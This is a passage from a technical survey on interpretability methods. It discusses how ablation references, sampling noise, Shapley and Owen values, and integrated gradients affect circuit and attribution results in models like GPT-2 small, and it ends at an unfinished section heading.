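Using differences removes the dependence on where zero lies, but the analyst still has to choose the reference. Interpretability researchers mostly use one of four replacements. Besides zero and mean ablation, they use resample ablation, which takes the part's value from another prompt. This can be a random prompt or, as in activation patching, a matched counterfactual. Optimal ablation, from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, uses the constant that does the least damage on average:

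$$a^{*} = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\, a),\, M(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M(x; a)$ is its output when the part has the value $a$ on every prompt, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are.

For example, suppose a part has the value 1 on half of the prompts and 3 on the other half, and the model simply outputs this value. We measure the damage as the average squared error:

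| Replacement | Value used | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5 |
| Random resampling | 1 or 3, at random | 2 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 |
| Optimal | 2 | 1 |

None of the four replacements contains information about the current prompt, so they all remove the same information. The additional damage from zero replacement and random resampling must have another cause, which Li and Janson call spoofing. In spoofing, the replacement makes the rest of the model act as if it had received a different prompt, or gives it a combination of activations that did not occur in training.

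They proved that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant. The expected damage from a random replacement is an average over the constants it could be, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best of them. In the example, the mean is optimal because the model is linear and the error is squared, but in a real network the mean and the optimal constant can differ considerably.

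For the median head or MLP in GPT-2 small, on the recipient-naming task, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as random resampling, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. So most of the damage the older methods measured on this task came from spoofing. The choice of ablation also changed how the parts ranked. The rank correlation with the ranking from matched counterfactual prompts was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for random resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

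Optimal ablation doesn't fully settle which reference to use, because the best constant changes with the task's prompts and measure of damage. Although a constant can't carry information specific to one prompt, it can carry information that all the prompts share, such as that the next word should be a name. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, also reports that optimal ablation's running time becomes prohibitive as models grow.

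Choosing a reference for images involves a similar compromise. A common test of explanations for image classifiers removes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest and records how quickly the class score falls. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used this test to rank more than 15 attribution methods, and found that the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed pixels.

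The choice of reference can change which input ranks as more important, even in a linear model. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 5$. If removing an input means setting it to zero, removing $x_1$ changes the output by 3 and removing $x_2$ changes it by 5, so multiplying each input by its gradient ranks them correctly. If removal instead shifts each input by the same amount, the effects are in the ratio 3 to 1, and the gradient alone ranks them correctly.

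Replacements that removed more information also tended to produce images less like the training data. Realistic generated content can leave the evidence in place. For example, a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them can still do so if generated snow replaces the background. Picard and colleagues therefore generated a replacement image for each model that brings the activations just before its last layer close to zero. This image balanced removing information and staying close to the training data better than the standard replacements did.

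### How much do circuits change?

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to name the recipient. The original study replaced the outputs of heads outside the circuit with averages over prompts, and the circuit alone recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that the score fell when the replacement values came from individual prompts and rose when they were averaged over more prompts.

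Two choices other than the reference also changed the score. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, and replacing activations at every token position, instead of only at those the circuit leaves out, lowered it. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. Seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed each used a different combination of settings, so their faithfulness scores aren't directly comparable.

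Many faithfulness formulas, including the one from Arora and colleagues, also depend on the reference because they subtract the fully ablated model's score. In the earlier example, the whole model scored 4.5, the circuit 4.1 and the fully ablated model 0.5, so faithfulness was 0.9. If another reference lowers the fully ablated score to −1.5 and the circuit still scores 4.1, faithfulness rises to 5.6/6, or about 0.93, although the circuit performs no better.

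The reference can also determine which connections belong in the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer compiled from a short program. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The attention head uses only the token positions from one of its incoming connections. These positions are the same for every input of the same length, so resampling the connection changes nothing and it doesn't belong in the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information, so the connection is essential under that reference.

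Earlier researchers tested three circuit-finding methods that used or approximated resampling, but they treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer. All three methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit that resampling requires, and scored connections instead of whole parts, all three methods found that circuit perfectly.

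Miller and colleagues conclude that the reference is part of the task's definition. If every prompt calls for a name, replacing an activation with its mean across those prompts keeps the information that a name comes next, while replacing it with zero removes that information. Mean ablation therefore suits a study of how the model picks the right name, and zero ablation suits one that also covers how the model decides to output a name.

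Some replacements are also stricter tests than others. If a part is irrelevant, replacing it with any value it normally takes should make no difference. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this condition was much harder to satisfy in early experiments than mean ablation, which tests only one value. The paper uses mean ablation anyway and argues that the loss of rigour isn't too serious.

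Zero ablation can make an unimportant set of parts look important. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) reports a test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that kept one set of attention heads and set the rest to zero. For several languages, keeping a comparison set called "Near-zero" preserved more accuracy than keeping the circuit, even though removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. Setting the other heads to zero may have improved the comparison set's accuracy by removing heads that interfered with the task.

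Some conclusions hold under several references. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divides GPT-2 small into 24 groups of parts and ranks them by their importance for recalling facts. The first-layer MLP ranked highest under zero ablation, mean ablation and swapping in values from another prompt, although the effects differed in size.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models. With one of their two scoring methods, removing another task's circuit lowered a task's accuracy almost as much as removing its own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. The paper's broader conclusion held under both zero and mean ablation.

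*Induction Meets Biology* (2026) traces how protein models recognise repeated segments, using several ways of corrupting the sequence. The choice of corruption affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it revealed, and the circuits from one kind of corruption were largely contained in those from the others. When two circuits used different references, comparing which large parts matter most therefore seems safer than comparing their exact size or faithfulness.

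### Reference dependence or sampling noise?

Two circuits can also differ because the researchers used different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much variation comes from the prompts alone. They computed exact patching scores for every connection in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient. Across prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the scores from gradients, using edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

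This variation carries over to the circuits. Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets, and used each one to extract a circuit. The overlap between circuits (the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either) averaged only 0.561 across three models and three tasks, even though the method of choosing the reference stayed the same.

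They also varied the settings on an instruction-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters. On subject-verb agreement, using mean activations instead of values from corrupted prompts barely changed the circuit. The two versions had 24 and 25 connections, with an overlap of 0.96. On a task about picking a later year, the mean gave 28 connections and the corrupted prompts gave 16, with an overlap of 0.571. Since 16/28 is 0.571, the larger circuit must contain all of the smaller one, so switching from corrupted prompts to the mean only added connections.

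The method of computing the mean mattered more on this task. The ordinary mean gave a circuit of 28 connections, and a separate mean for each token position gave a circuit of 33. The two circuits had only 14 connections in common.

On the task of naming the recipient, the circuit found using position-specific means had 6 connections and the one found using corrupted prompts had 7, with only 2 in common. However, the first circuit's answers differed from the full model's on 82% of prompts and the second's on 69%, so neither circuit matched the model well.

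Resampling the prompts alone gave an average overlap of 0.561, so sampling noise could explain an overlap as low as 0.571 between circuits extracted with different references. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models and tasks. A better test would be to extract circuits with both references from each of many resampled datasets. If circuits from different references overlap less than circuits from the same reference, the reference is responsible for the extra difference. Using more prompts would also help because it reduces sampling noise without removing reference dependence.

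Sampling noise can't explain some of these differences. The connection in the tiny compiled transformer carries only position information on every input, so more data wouldn't make zero ablation and resampling agree. In GPT-2 small, a trained model, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by removing them one at a time. A backup head outranked another head 60% of the time with zero ablation, 69% with resampling and 75% with the mean, and each figure varied by only about one percentage point across four sets of prompts. Their own ranking, which accounts for the name movers' absence, gave between 94% and 97% with every replacement they tried.

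## What do Shapley values repair, and what do they leave open?

When a part's score depends on the order in which parts are removed, one remedy is to average the score over every possible order. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the players' joint earnings in a cooperative game. Economists and machine-learning researchers now use it to divide an effect among its causes. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but the scores still depend on the basis, the reference and the list of parts.

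### Averaging over every order

Suppose there are $n$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the outcome when the parts in the set $S$ have their actual values and the others have their reference values. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all parts. The bracket is the effect of changing part $i$ after the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ possible orders in which exactly those parts come before it.

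In the earlier example of pay as hours times wage, hours add 2 or 4 and the wage adds 3 or 1, depending on the order. Averaging over both orders gives 3 for hours and 2 for the wage, which sum to the full rise of 5. Each factor gets half of the interaction term. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that interactions among more factors are also divided equally, so each factor in a three-way interaction gets a third.

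Anthony Shorrocks applied this idea to inequality. Each cause of inequality is a player, and $v(S)$ is the inequality that results when only the causes in $S$ are present. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025) recommend the method for economic models whose inputs interact and consider it underused.

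Much of the Shapley value's appeal comes from a uniqueness theorem. As Kwon, Lee and Pouliot explain in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024), no other rule has all four of these properties: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable parts get equal scores, parts that never change the outcome get zero, and a part's score for the sum of two outcomes is the sum of its scores for each.

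In circuits, noising and denoising give different results for AND and OR gates. The Shapley value resolves this difference by assigning ½ to every input of both gates, so it misses none of them. But because the scores are the same, they don't distinguish an AND gate from an OR gate.

### Integrated gradients as a continuous version

The Shapley value averages over orders in which each factor changes in a single jump. Suppose we instead cut each change into thousands of tiny steps and shuffle all the steps together. In nearly every shuffled order, the factors advance at about the same pace, so the path stays close to a straight line. As the steps get smaller, the average over orders approaches the Aumann–Shapley value, which has the same formula as integrated gradients.

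On the straight line from (1, 1) to (3, 2), hours are $1+2\alpha$ and the wage is $1+\alpha$. The gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so the shares are

$$\text{hours: } 2\int_0^1 (1+\alpha)\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad \text{wage: } \int_0^1 (1+2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2.$$

These match the Shapley values. The two methods agree when the function is linear in each variable separately, as $xy$ is, but can differ for other functions. For $x^3y$, with both variables rising from 0 to 1, neither variable has any effect alone, so the Shapley value gives each of them ½. Integrated gradients gives ¾ to $x$ and ¼ to $y$, because the gradient with respect to $x$ is three times the gradient with respect to $y$ all along the straight line.

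Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ when an output saturates. Let the output be $2x + y$ up to a maximum of 1, and let both variables again rise from 0 to 1. Either variable alone can bring the output to its maximum, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Integrated gradients gives $x$ two thirds and $y$ one third, because $x$ contributes twice as much as $y$ before the output levels off.

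The Shapley value uses only combinations in which each part is fully changed or not changed at all, while integrated gradients uses blends of the two states. Neither is clearly better for a neural network, because a blend and a combination of activations from two prompts may both be states the network never produces by itself.

### The basis still determines the shares

Now describe the same pay rise by the sum $u = x + y$ and the difference $w = x - y$ of hours and wage. Pay is then $(u^2 - w^2)/4$. The sum rises from 2 to 5 and the difference from 0 to 1, so their contributions are

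$$\frac{5^2-2^2}{4} = 5.25, \qquad -\frac{1^2-0^2}{4} = -0.25.$$

Both orders give these numbers, and so do the Shapley value and integrated gradients, because pay is now a function of $u$ plus a function of $w$. The order did matter in the original coordinates, so the basis determines both the shares and whether there is any path dependence to remove.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the interaction between an attention head and everything that bypasses it is the same in every basis. In that case, the two parts stayed fixed and only the coordinates within them changed, but here the new coordinates mix hours with wages.

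A lack of interactions is weak evidence that a basis is meaningful or that its shares are the true ones. Every quadratic function has a basis without interactions, given by the eigenvectors of its matrix of second derivatives. The sum and difference of hours and wage form such a basis, but the sum isn't a natural quantity, and it depends on the units. If we measure the wage in cents instead of dollars, the sum contributes 77.52 dollars and the difference contributes −72.52 dollars, still with no path dependence. The shares of hours and wage, by contrast, are 3 and 2 dollars in either unit.

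In a neural network, the second derivatives usually vary from one activation to another, so we can't expect a single linear change of basis to remove all the interactions.

### Splitting one feature changes another's score

The Shapley value also depends on the list of parts. Suppose either of two features, A and B, is enough to produce a behaviour worth 1. Whichever is added first gets all the credit, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of ½. If we replace B with two copies, each still sufficient, any of the three features could be first, and A's score falls to ⅓ even though A itself hasn't changed.

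Splitting can also raise a score. If the behaviour needs both A and B, each again gets ½. If we replace B with two copies, either of which can work with A, then A completes the behaviour in four of the six orders, all except the two in which it comes first, so its score rises to ⅔. Feature splitting in a larger dictionary can raise or lower scores in the same way, so a feature that two dictionaries share may still get different Shapley values in them.

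Integrated gradients avoids one version of this problem. Suppose the output is $ab^2$, where both variables rise from 0 to 1, and we split $b$ into two halves that the network adds together. The Shapley value of $a$ falls from 0.5 to about 0.42, but its integrated gradient stays at ⅓ because the sum of the halves follows the same path as $b$ did. But if we replace $b$ with two copies that are each as strong as the original, the sum changes, and integrated gradients can change too.

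Economists call this problem dependence on the level of disaggregation. In 1982, Shorrocks proposed that an income source's contribution to inequality shouldn't depend on how many other sources the analyst distinguishes. He showed that only one rule satisfies this condition and five others. Under that rule, a source's share of inequality is its covariance with total income, divided by the variance of total income.

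The resulting percentages are the same for every measure of inequality, which Chantreuil and Trannoy (2011), in *Inequality decomposition values*, consider a defect. Some measures respond more to differences among the rich, and others to differences among the poor. If two sources differ only in how they divide money between the two richest people, their contributions should depend on how much the measure responds to that difference. The Shapley value allows this, but it makes a source's contribution depend on how the other sources are grouped. In one of their examples, merging capital income with social allowances raises the contribution of wages to the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, from about 0.05 to about 0.09.

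### The Owen value

Guillermo Owen's 1977 extension of the Shapley value recovers part of this independence. The analyst first sorts the parts into groups. The Owen value then averages only over orders in which the members of each group come one after another. Huettner and Sunder (2012), in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit*, give the number of such orders for groups $G_1, \dots, G_m$ as

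$$m!\,\prod_{s=1}^{m} |G_s|!.$$

With A in one group and the two copies of B in another, there are four such orders instead of six:

| Order | Feature that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B₁, B₂ | A |
| A, B₂, B₁ | A |
| B₁, B₂, A | B₁ |
| B₂, B₁, A | B₂ |

A's score is back to ½, and each copy of B gets ¼. A keeps this score however many copies of B we make, as long as all the copies belong to one group.

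Chantreuil and Trannoy illustrate the same effect with three people who receive labour income, capital income, means-tested benefits and family allowances. The Shapley value of labour income's contribution to the Gini index is −0.057. It is negative because most of the benefits go to the person who earns the least, and labour income offsets them. Merging the two kinds of benefit changes the value to −0.014. Its Owen value, with the two market incomes in one group and the two benefits in another, is −0.043 in both cases.

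The protection applies only to splits in other groups. If we divided capital income into interest and dividends, labour income's Owen value could change, because labour and capital income are in the same group.

The nested Shapley value, an earlier method that Sastre and Trannoy promoted, also divides the total among groups and then among each group's members. Huettner and Sunder point out that it can credit a variable that explains nothing, just because the variable shares a group with useful ones. The Owen value gives such a variable zero.

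Grouping also removes some of the dependence on the basis. Huettner and Sunder used 31 variables in seven groups to explain the wages of 850 German men. One group, made up of schooling, a cognitive test score and the product of the two, accounted for 33.2% of the variance that the regression explained. If we replaced schooling and the test score with their sum and difference, the shares of the individual variables could change, but the group's share would stay the same, because the fit of a regression depends only on the space its variables span. Similarly, the score of a group of activation coordinates doesn't depend on which coordinates we use inside the group, provided that we always replace all their values together.

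The remaining difficulty is choosing the groups. Economists often have conventional groups, such as market income and benefits, but circuit researchers have to decide which dictionary features count as versions of one another. Two reasonable choices can lead to different scores.

### The reference still matters

Averaging over orders still requires a choice of what it means to remove a part. Chantreuil and Trannoy consider two ways to remove an income source: giving nobody that income, or dividing it equally among everyone. Suppose a government pays everyone the same amount. If removing the payment means that nobody gets it, its contribution to the Gini index is negative, because it makes relative differences smaller. If removing it means dividing it equally, its contribution is zero, because it is already divided equally. Similarly, a feature that is equally active on every prompt can have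 a nonzero score under zero ablation, but its score under mean ablation is zero.

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) gives a medical example in which the choice of values for absent measurements reverses a score's sign. The example explains why a model predicted different mortality for a 40-year-old and a 35-year-old with different blood-test results. When absent measurements took the younger person's values, age had a score of 0.1, meaning it raised the predicted risk. When they took values that were likely given the measurements already included, age had a score of −0.26, as if being older lowered the risk.

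The negative score arose because the older person's magnesium level was typical of someone older still. In orders where magnesium came before age, the method first assumed this higher age. Including the person's actual age then lowered the predicted risk. Both scores are correctly calculated Shapley values, but the negative one reflects correlations between the measurements as well as the model's use of age.

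### What an average can hide

A part can have large effects and still get a Shapley value of zero. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) gives this example, in which each input is 0 or 1:

$$f(y_1,y_2) = -1 + 2y_1 + 2y_2 - 4y_1y_2.$$

The output is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is on and −1 otherwise. Switching on an input raises the output by 2 when the other is off and lowers it by 2 when the other is on. These effects average to zero, so both Shapley values are zero, even though the two inputs fully determine the output.

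Similarly, in GPT-2 small, removing the heads outside the circuit for naming the recipient hurts performance if the circuit is intact but helps if the circuit has already been removed. If we treat the circuit and the other heads as two parts, the circuit's Shapley value is about 3.5 and the other heads' is about 0.2. Averaging the two effects of removing the other heads hides their opposite signs, as can happen in an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, and makes these heads look almost irrelevant.

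Different functions can also have the same Shapley values. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers $f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3$, where each input is 1 and its reference value is 0. Each input gets a score of 1, as it would if the function were $X_1 + X_2 + X_3$. But setting $X_2$ to 0 lowers the first function by 2 and the second by 1. The paper proposes giving $X_2$ and $X_3$ a joint score instead of dividing their interaction between them.

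*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) takes the objection further. It argues that Shapley values suit additive models but are hard to interpret for other models, because they don't show which change in the data would alter the prediction most. This objection seems strong when the aim is to predict the effect of an intervention. It matters less when dividing a total, though a reader who sees only the scores may not know how much of each score comes from interactions.

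An analyst can also report some interactions. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes $n$-Shapley values, which include interactions among up to $n$ parts. When $n$ equals the total number of parts, these values describe the function's behaviour exactly, but there can be up to $2^n - 1$ of them. In the pay example, they are the three separate terms that Naszodi recommends reporting.

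Leaving out interactions among three or more components can cause new errors. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks attention heads for pruning by each head's own term plus half of its interactions with every other head. The total it divides is based on the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, not on task performance. If we applied the same shortcut to three features, each sufficient for a behaviour worth 1, each feature would have an effect of 1 alone and an interaction of −1 with each of the others. Every score would be 1 − ½ − ½ = 0. The correct score is ⅓, and the difference is each feature's share of the omitted three-way interaction.

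### How much computation do they need?

Computing exact Shapley values requires the outcome for every subset of the parts, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional part. Ten parts have 1,024 subsets, the 26 heads of the recipient circuit have about 67 million, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about $2 \times 10^{43}$. Integrated gradients needs only a few backward passes, regardless of the number of parts.

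Analysts usually estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders. For each order, they remove the parts one by one and record how much each removal changes the model's output, which takes about one run of the model per part. A thousand orders of 144 heads would require about 144,000 runs. The error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

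Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made sampling practical for an image classifier with 17,216 filters, which are its counterparts of neurons. They removed a filter by fixing its output at its average value. Removing the ten filters with the highest scores lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by a method based on integrated gradients, it took about twice as many removals to produce a similar drop in accuracy.

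The calculation used two shortcuts. One was to stop removing filters in a given order once the network had lost nearly all its accuracy, and to count the remaining filters' effects in that order as zero. This made the calculation about ten times faster, which suggests that the network usually failed after losing around a tenth of its filters. The scores therefore mostly measure how much a filter matters in a network that is still largely intact.

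The other shortcut was to continue sampling only for filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. In a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this cut the number of samples for most filters from about 100,000 to fewer than 10,000. Ghorbani and Zou still list the amount of computation as a drawback.

Grouping inputs can reduce computation much more. An ungrouped Shapley decomposition of the German wage regression would need 2³¹ regressions, more than two billion. Huettner and Sunder left three groups of control variables undivided, so their Owen values need only 768 regressions, which took 0.4 seconds. Audoly and colleagues also recommend grouping for this reason.

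They also warn that reading contributions as proportions can mislead if the outcome can be negative, because some contributions may then be negative. Contributions can be negative even if the outcome never is. In Chantreuil and Trannoy's example, labour income made a negative contribution to the Gini index, which can't fall below zero.

If some of the required runs take too much compute, an analyst can calculate bounds on the Shapley values instead. Kwon and colleagues find the highest and lowest values consistent with the known outcomes and with any limits the analyst assumes for the unknown ones. Suppose parts A and B together produce an effect of 1 and B alone produces 0.4, but we know only that A alone produces between 0 and 1. A's Shapley value is then between 0.3 and 0.8, and B's is between 0.2 and 0.7. The upper bounds add up to 1.5, which is more than the total effect of 1, so we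 can't use them together as a decomposition.

### Dividing a head's score among query, key and value

Exact Shapley values take little compute when there are only three players. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) used them to divide an attention head's score among its queries, keys and values. They scored the head by how far its output moves in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. To find this direction, they ran each answer through the model by itself and took the difference between the two last-layer activations.

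They then calculated the head's output for all eight ways of taking its queries, keys and values from the clean prompt or the corrupted one. If $S_{QK}$ is the score when only the queries and keys are clean, and the other subscripts work the same way, the query's share is

$$\phi_Q = \tfrac13\big[S_Q - S_\varnothing\big] + \tfrac16\big[S_{QK} - S_K\big] + \tfrac16\big[S_{QV} - S_V\big] + \tfrac13\big[S_{QKV} - S_{KV}\big].$$

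In GPT-2 small, the name movers' scores came mostly from their queries. The scores of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name came mostly from their keys.

The method always swaps whole query, key or value vectors, so rewriting the head's weights without changing its function can't affect the result. It can also show whether queries or keys matter more, unlike the sum of weight-times-gradient products. The shares still depend on the corrupted prompt. If the two prompts differ only in their last token, the earlier keys are identical, so they can't receive any credit.

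Saurez and colleagues used the three shares to weight the connections into each head. On the recipient task in GPT-2 small, their circuits' faithfulness was 0.06 away from the ideal, compared with 0.03 for edge attribution patching. They attribute part of the gap to simplifications, such as using only the final token and ignoring normalisation. The comparison tests the whole method, so it doesn't show whether the Shapley weights improve on simpler ones.

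### Shapley values for edges

Wang and colleagues developed Shapley Flow, which scores the edges of a causal graph instead of its nodes. They treat each edge as a channel that passes its source's current value to its target. If an edge is removed, the target uses the source's reference value instead. Shapley Flow averages over different orders of adding edges so that it doesn't miss the inputs of OR gates.

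Shapley Flow uses only update orders in which each change travels all the way to the output before the next one starts. As a result, the scores of the edges across any cut that separates the inputs from the output add up to the total effect, and the scores of the edges into an intermediate node add up to the same amount as the scores of the edges out of it.

Suppose one input feeds features A and B, and either is enough to produce an output of 1. The path through each feature gets ½. Adding a node to B's path that only passes its value on doesn't change the existing scores, so a chain of exact copies in successive layers wouldn't change the scores of the edges before it. But if we give the input a third edge, to a parallel copy of B, each path gets ⅓. Having B and its copy branch from a shared node restores A's ½ and gives the same scores as the Owen value. The shape of the graph therefore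 plays the same role as the Owen value's groups, and someone still has to choose that shape.

Wang and colleagues designed the method for causal relationships among a model's inputs, such as the effect of age on blood pressure, and the analyst has to supply the graph of these relationships. Supplying the graph is easier for a transformer, because the architecture already specifies the connections between heads and MLPs. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle, because the exact calculation requires trying every order of the outgoing edges at every node. Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orders for a model with 18 input measurements, whereas even GPT-2 small has tens of thousands of connections.

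## Which invariance axioms can an attribution method satisfy together?

Axioms are properties required of an attribution method, such as the four that uniquely determine the Shapley value. Invariance axioms require the scores to stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the units of a measurement. Several methods satisfy most of the usual axioms, but none of them can also be invariant to every linear change of basis.

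### The axioms and three methods

To apply the axioms to hidden units, let $x$ be a layer's activation vector, $x'$ its reference, and $f$ the function that the rest of the network computes from that layer. The table reverses the sign of attribution patching so that all three methods score the change from $x'$ to $x$.

| Axiom | Test | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
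|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up | Do the scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dummy | If $f$ never depends on a coordinate, is its score zero? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Are the scores for $af+bh$ equal to $a$ times the scores for $f$ plus $b$ times the scores for $h$? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | If swapping two coordinates never changes $f$, and they have equal values and equal references, are their scores equal? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
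| Implementation invariance | Do two networks that compute the same $f$ get the same scores? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shift invariance | If we add a constant vector to $x$ and $x'$ and adjust $f$ to compensate, do the scores stay the same? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Affine scale invariance | Do they stay the same if one coordinate $x_k$ becomes $cx_k+d$, with $c \neq 0$? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear invariance | Do they stay the same, apart from their order, if $x$ becomes $Ax$ for any invertible $A$? | No | No | No |

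*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) compares many more methods in a similar table. It leaves symmetry blank for gradient times input, which seems to be a mistake. If swapping two coordinates never changes the output and the two have equal values, their gradients are equal, and so are their scores.

Affine scale invariance comes from work by the economists Eric Friedman and Hervé Moulin on how people should share the cost of a joint project. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) applied it to machine learning in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In their example, a model takes temperature as an input, and the temperature's score shouldn't depend on whether we use Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the cost-sharing versions of integrated gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy this axiom.

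Shift invariance is harder to satisfy if the reference doesn't move with the activation. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then adjusted the first layer's biases to make a copy that gave the same outputs for pixel values from −1 to 0. Gradient times input gave different attributions for the two networks. So did integrated gradients with a reference of zero, because zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. Using black as the reference in both encodings fixed this, but it failed when they shifted the pixels by a checkerboard pattern, because the reference was still a uniform image. Integrated gradients would have given matching attributions if the reference had received the same shift, so the failure came from the rule for choosing the reference, not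 the formula.

For hidden units, implementation invariance shouldn't require equal scores for all the internal parts of two networks just because they compute the same output. The networks can compute it in different ways, and circuit analysis is meant to find such differences. The test in the table therefore compares only networks that compute the same output from the same hidden activations. Rewriting a head's value weights changes those activations, so a score that changes with the rewrite doesn't violate this axiom.

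Methods that pass scores back one layer at a time can fail even this weaker test. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with all three inputs at 1 and reference values of 0. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, a layer-by-layer Shapley method gives $x_3$ a score of 1/2 and the other two inputs 1/4 each. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, $x_1$ gets 1/2 instead. The Shapley value of the whole function gives each input 1/3. RelP has the same problem because it halves the gradient at each multiplication.

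### Is integrated gradients the only method that qualifies?

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They claimed that any method that satisfies the adding-up, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance axioms must accumulate gradients along a path from the reference to the input, with each coordinate moving in only one direction. They also claimed that the straight line is the only such path that satisfies symmetry.

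*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the four axioms don't imply this. The original argument relied on a cost-sharing theorem that assumes costs never fall as demand grows and nobody pays a negative share. Neither assumption holds for neural networks.

For example, suppose the output is $x_1x_2$ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1. A path could first go around the square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then go through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Accumulating gradients along this path satisfies all four axioms, but it gives the first input a score of −1 and the second a score of 2, even though raising either input never lowers the output. To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never falls as any coordinate moves from its reference towards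 its actual value. The remaining methods, which include the Shapley value, are averages over paths on which each coordinate moves in only one direction.

Symmetry also allows paths other than the straight line, as *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) points out. It applies only to coordinates with equal values and equal references, so a method can use a straight path for inputs with such coordinates and a curved path for others. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) rules out the curved paths by adding affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, we can rescale any problem so that every coordinate that changes runs from 0 to 1. The path must then have the same shape in every problem, and symmetry makes it the diagonal.

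This result assumes a single path. The Shapley value averages over many paths and passes the same tests, so we need another axiom to choose between the two methods. One candidate is proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to its coordinate when the output depends only on the sum of the coordinates and the reference is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with inputs of 5 and 1. Integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. The Shapley values are 170 and 46, so they violate proportionality.

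Another candidate axiom, demand monotonicity, favours the Shapley value over integrated gradients. It requires that if the output never falls when a coordinate rises, raising that coordinate must not lower its score. Suppose the output is the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, both reference values are zero, and $x_2$ is held at 3. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 4 lowers its integrated gradients score from 1 to 0, because $x_2$ becomes the smaller input and gets all the credit. The Shapley value of $x_1$ rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

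Sundararajan and Najmi derived a uniqueness theorem for each method from proportionality and demand monotonicity. Lundstrom and colleagues found that these theorems had the same gap as the 2017 argument, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the theorem for integrated gradients by adding the axiom about negative scores. They concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. Proportionality is still a reasonable requirement for features that write to the residual stream in the same direction, since the rest of the network depends only on their sum.

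### Why integrated gradients nearly survives a change of basis

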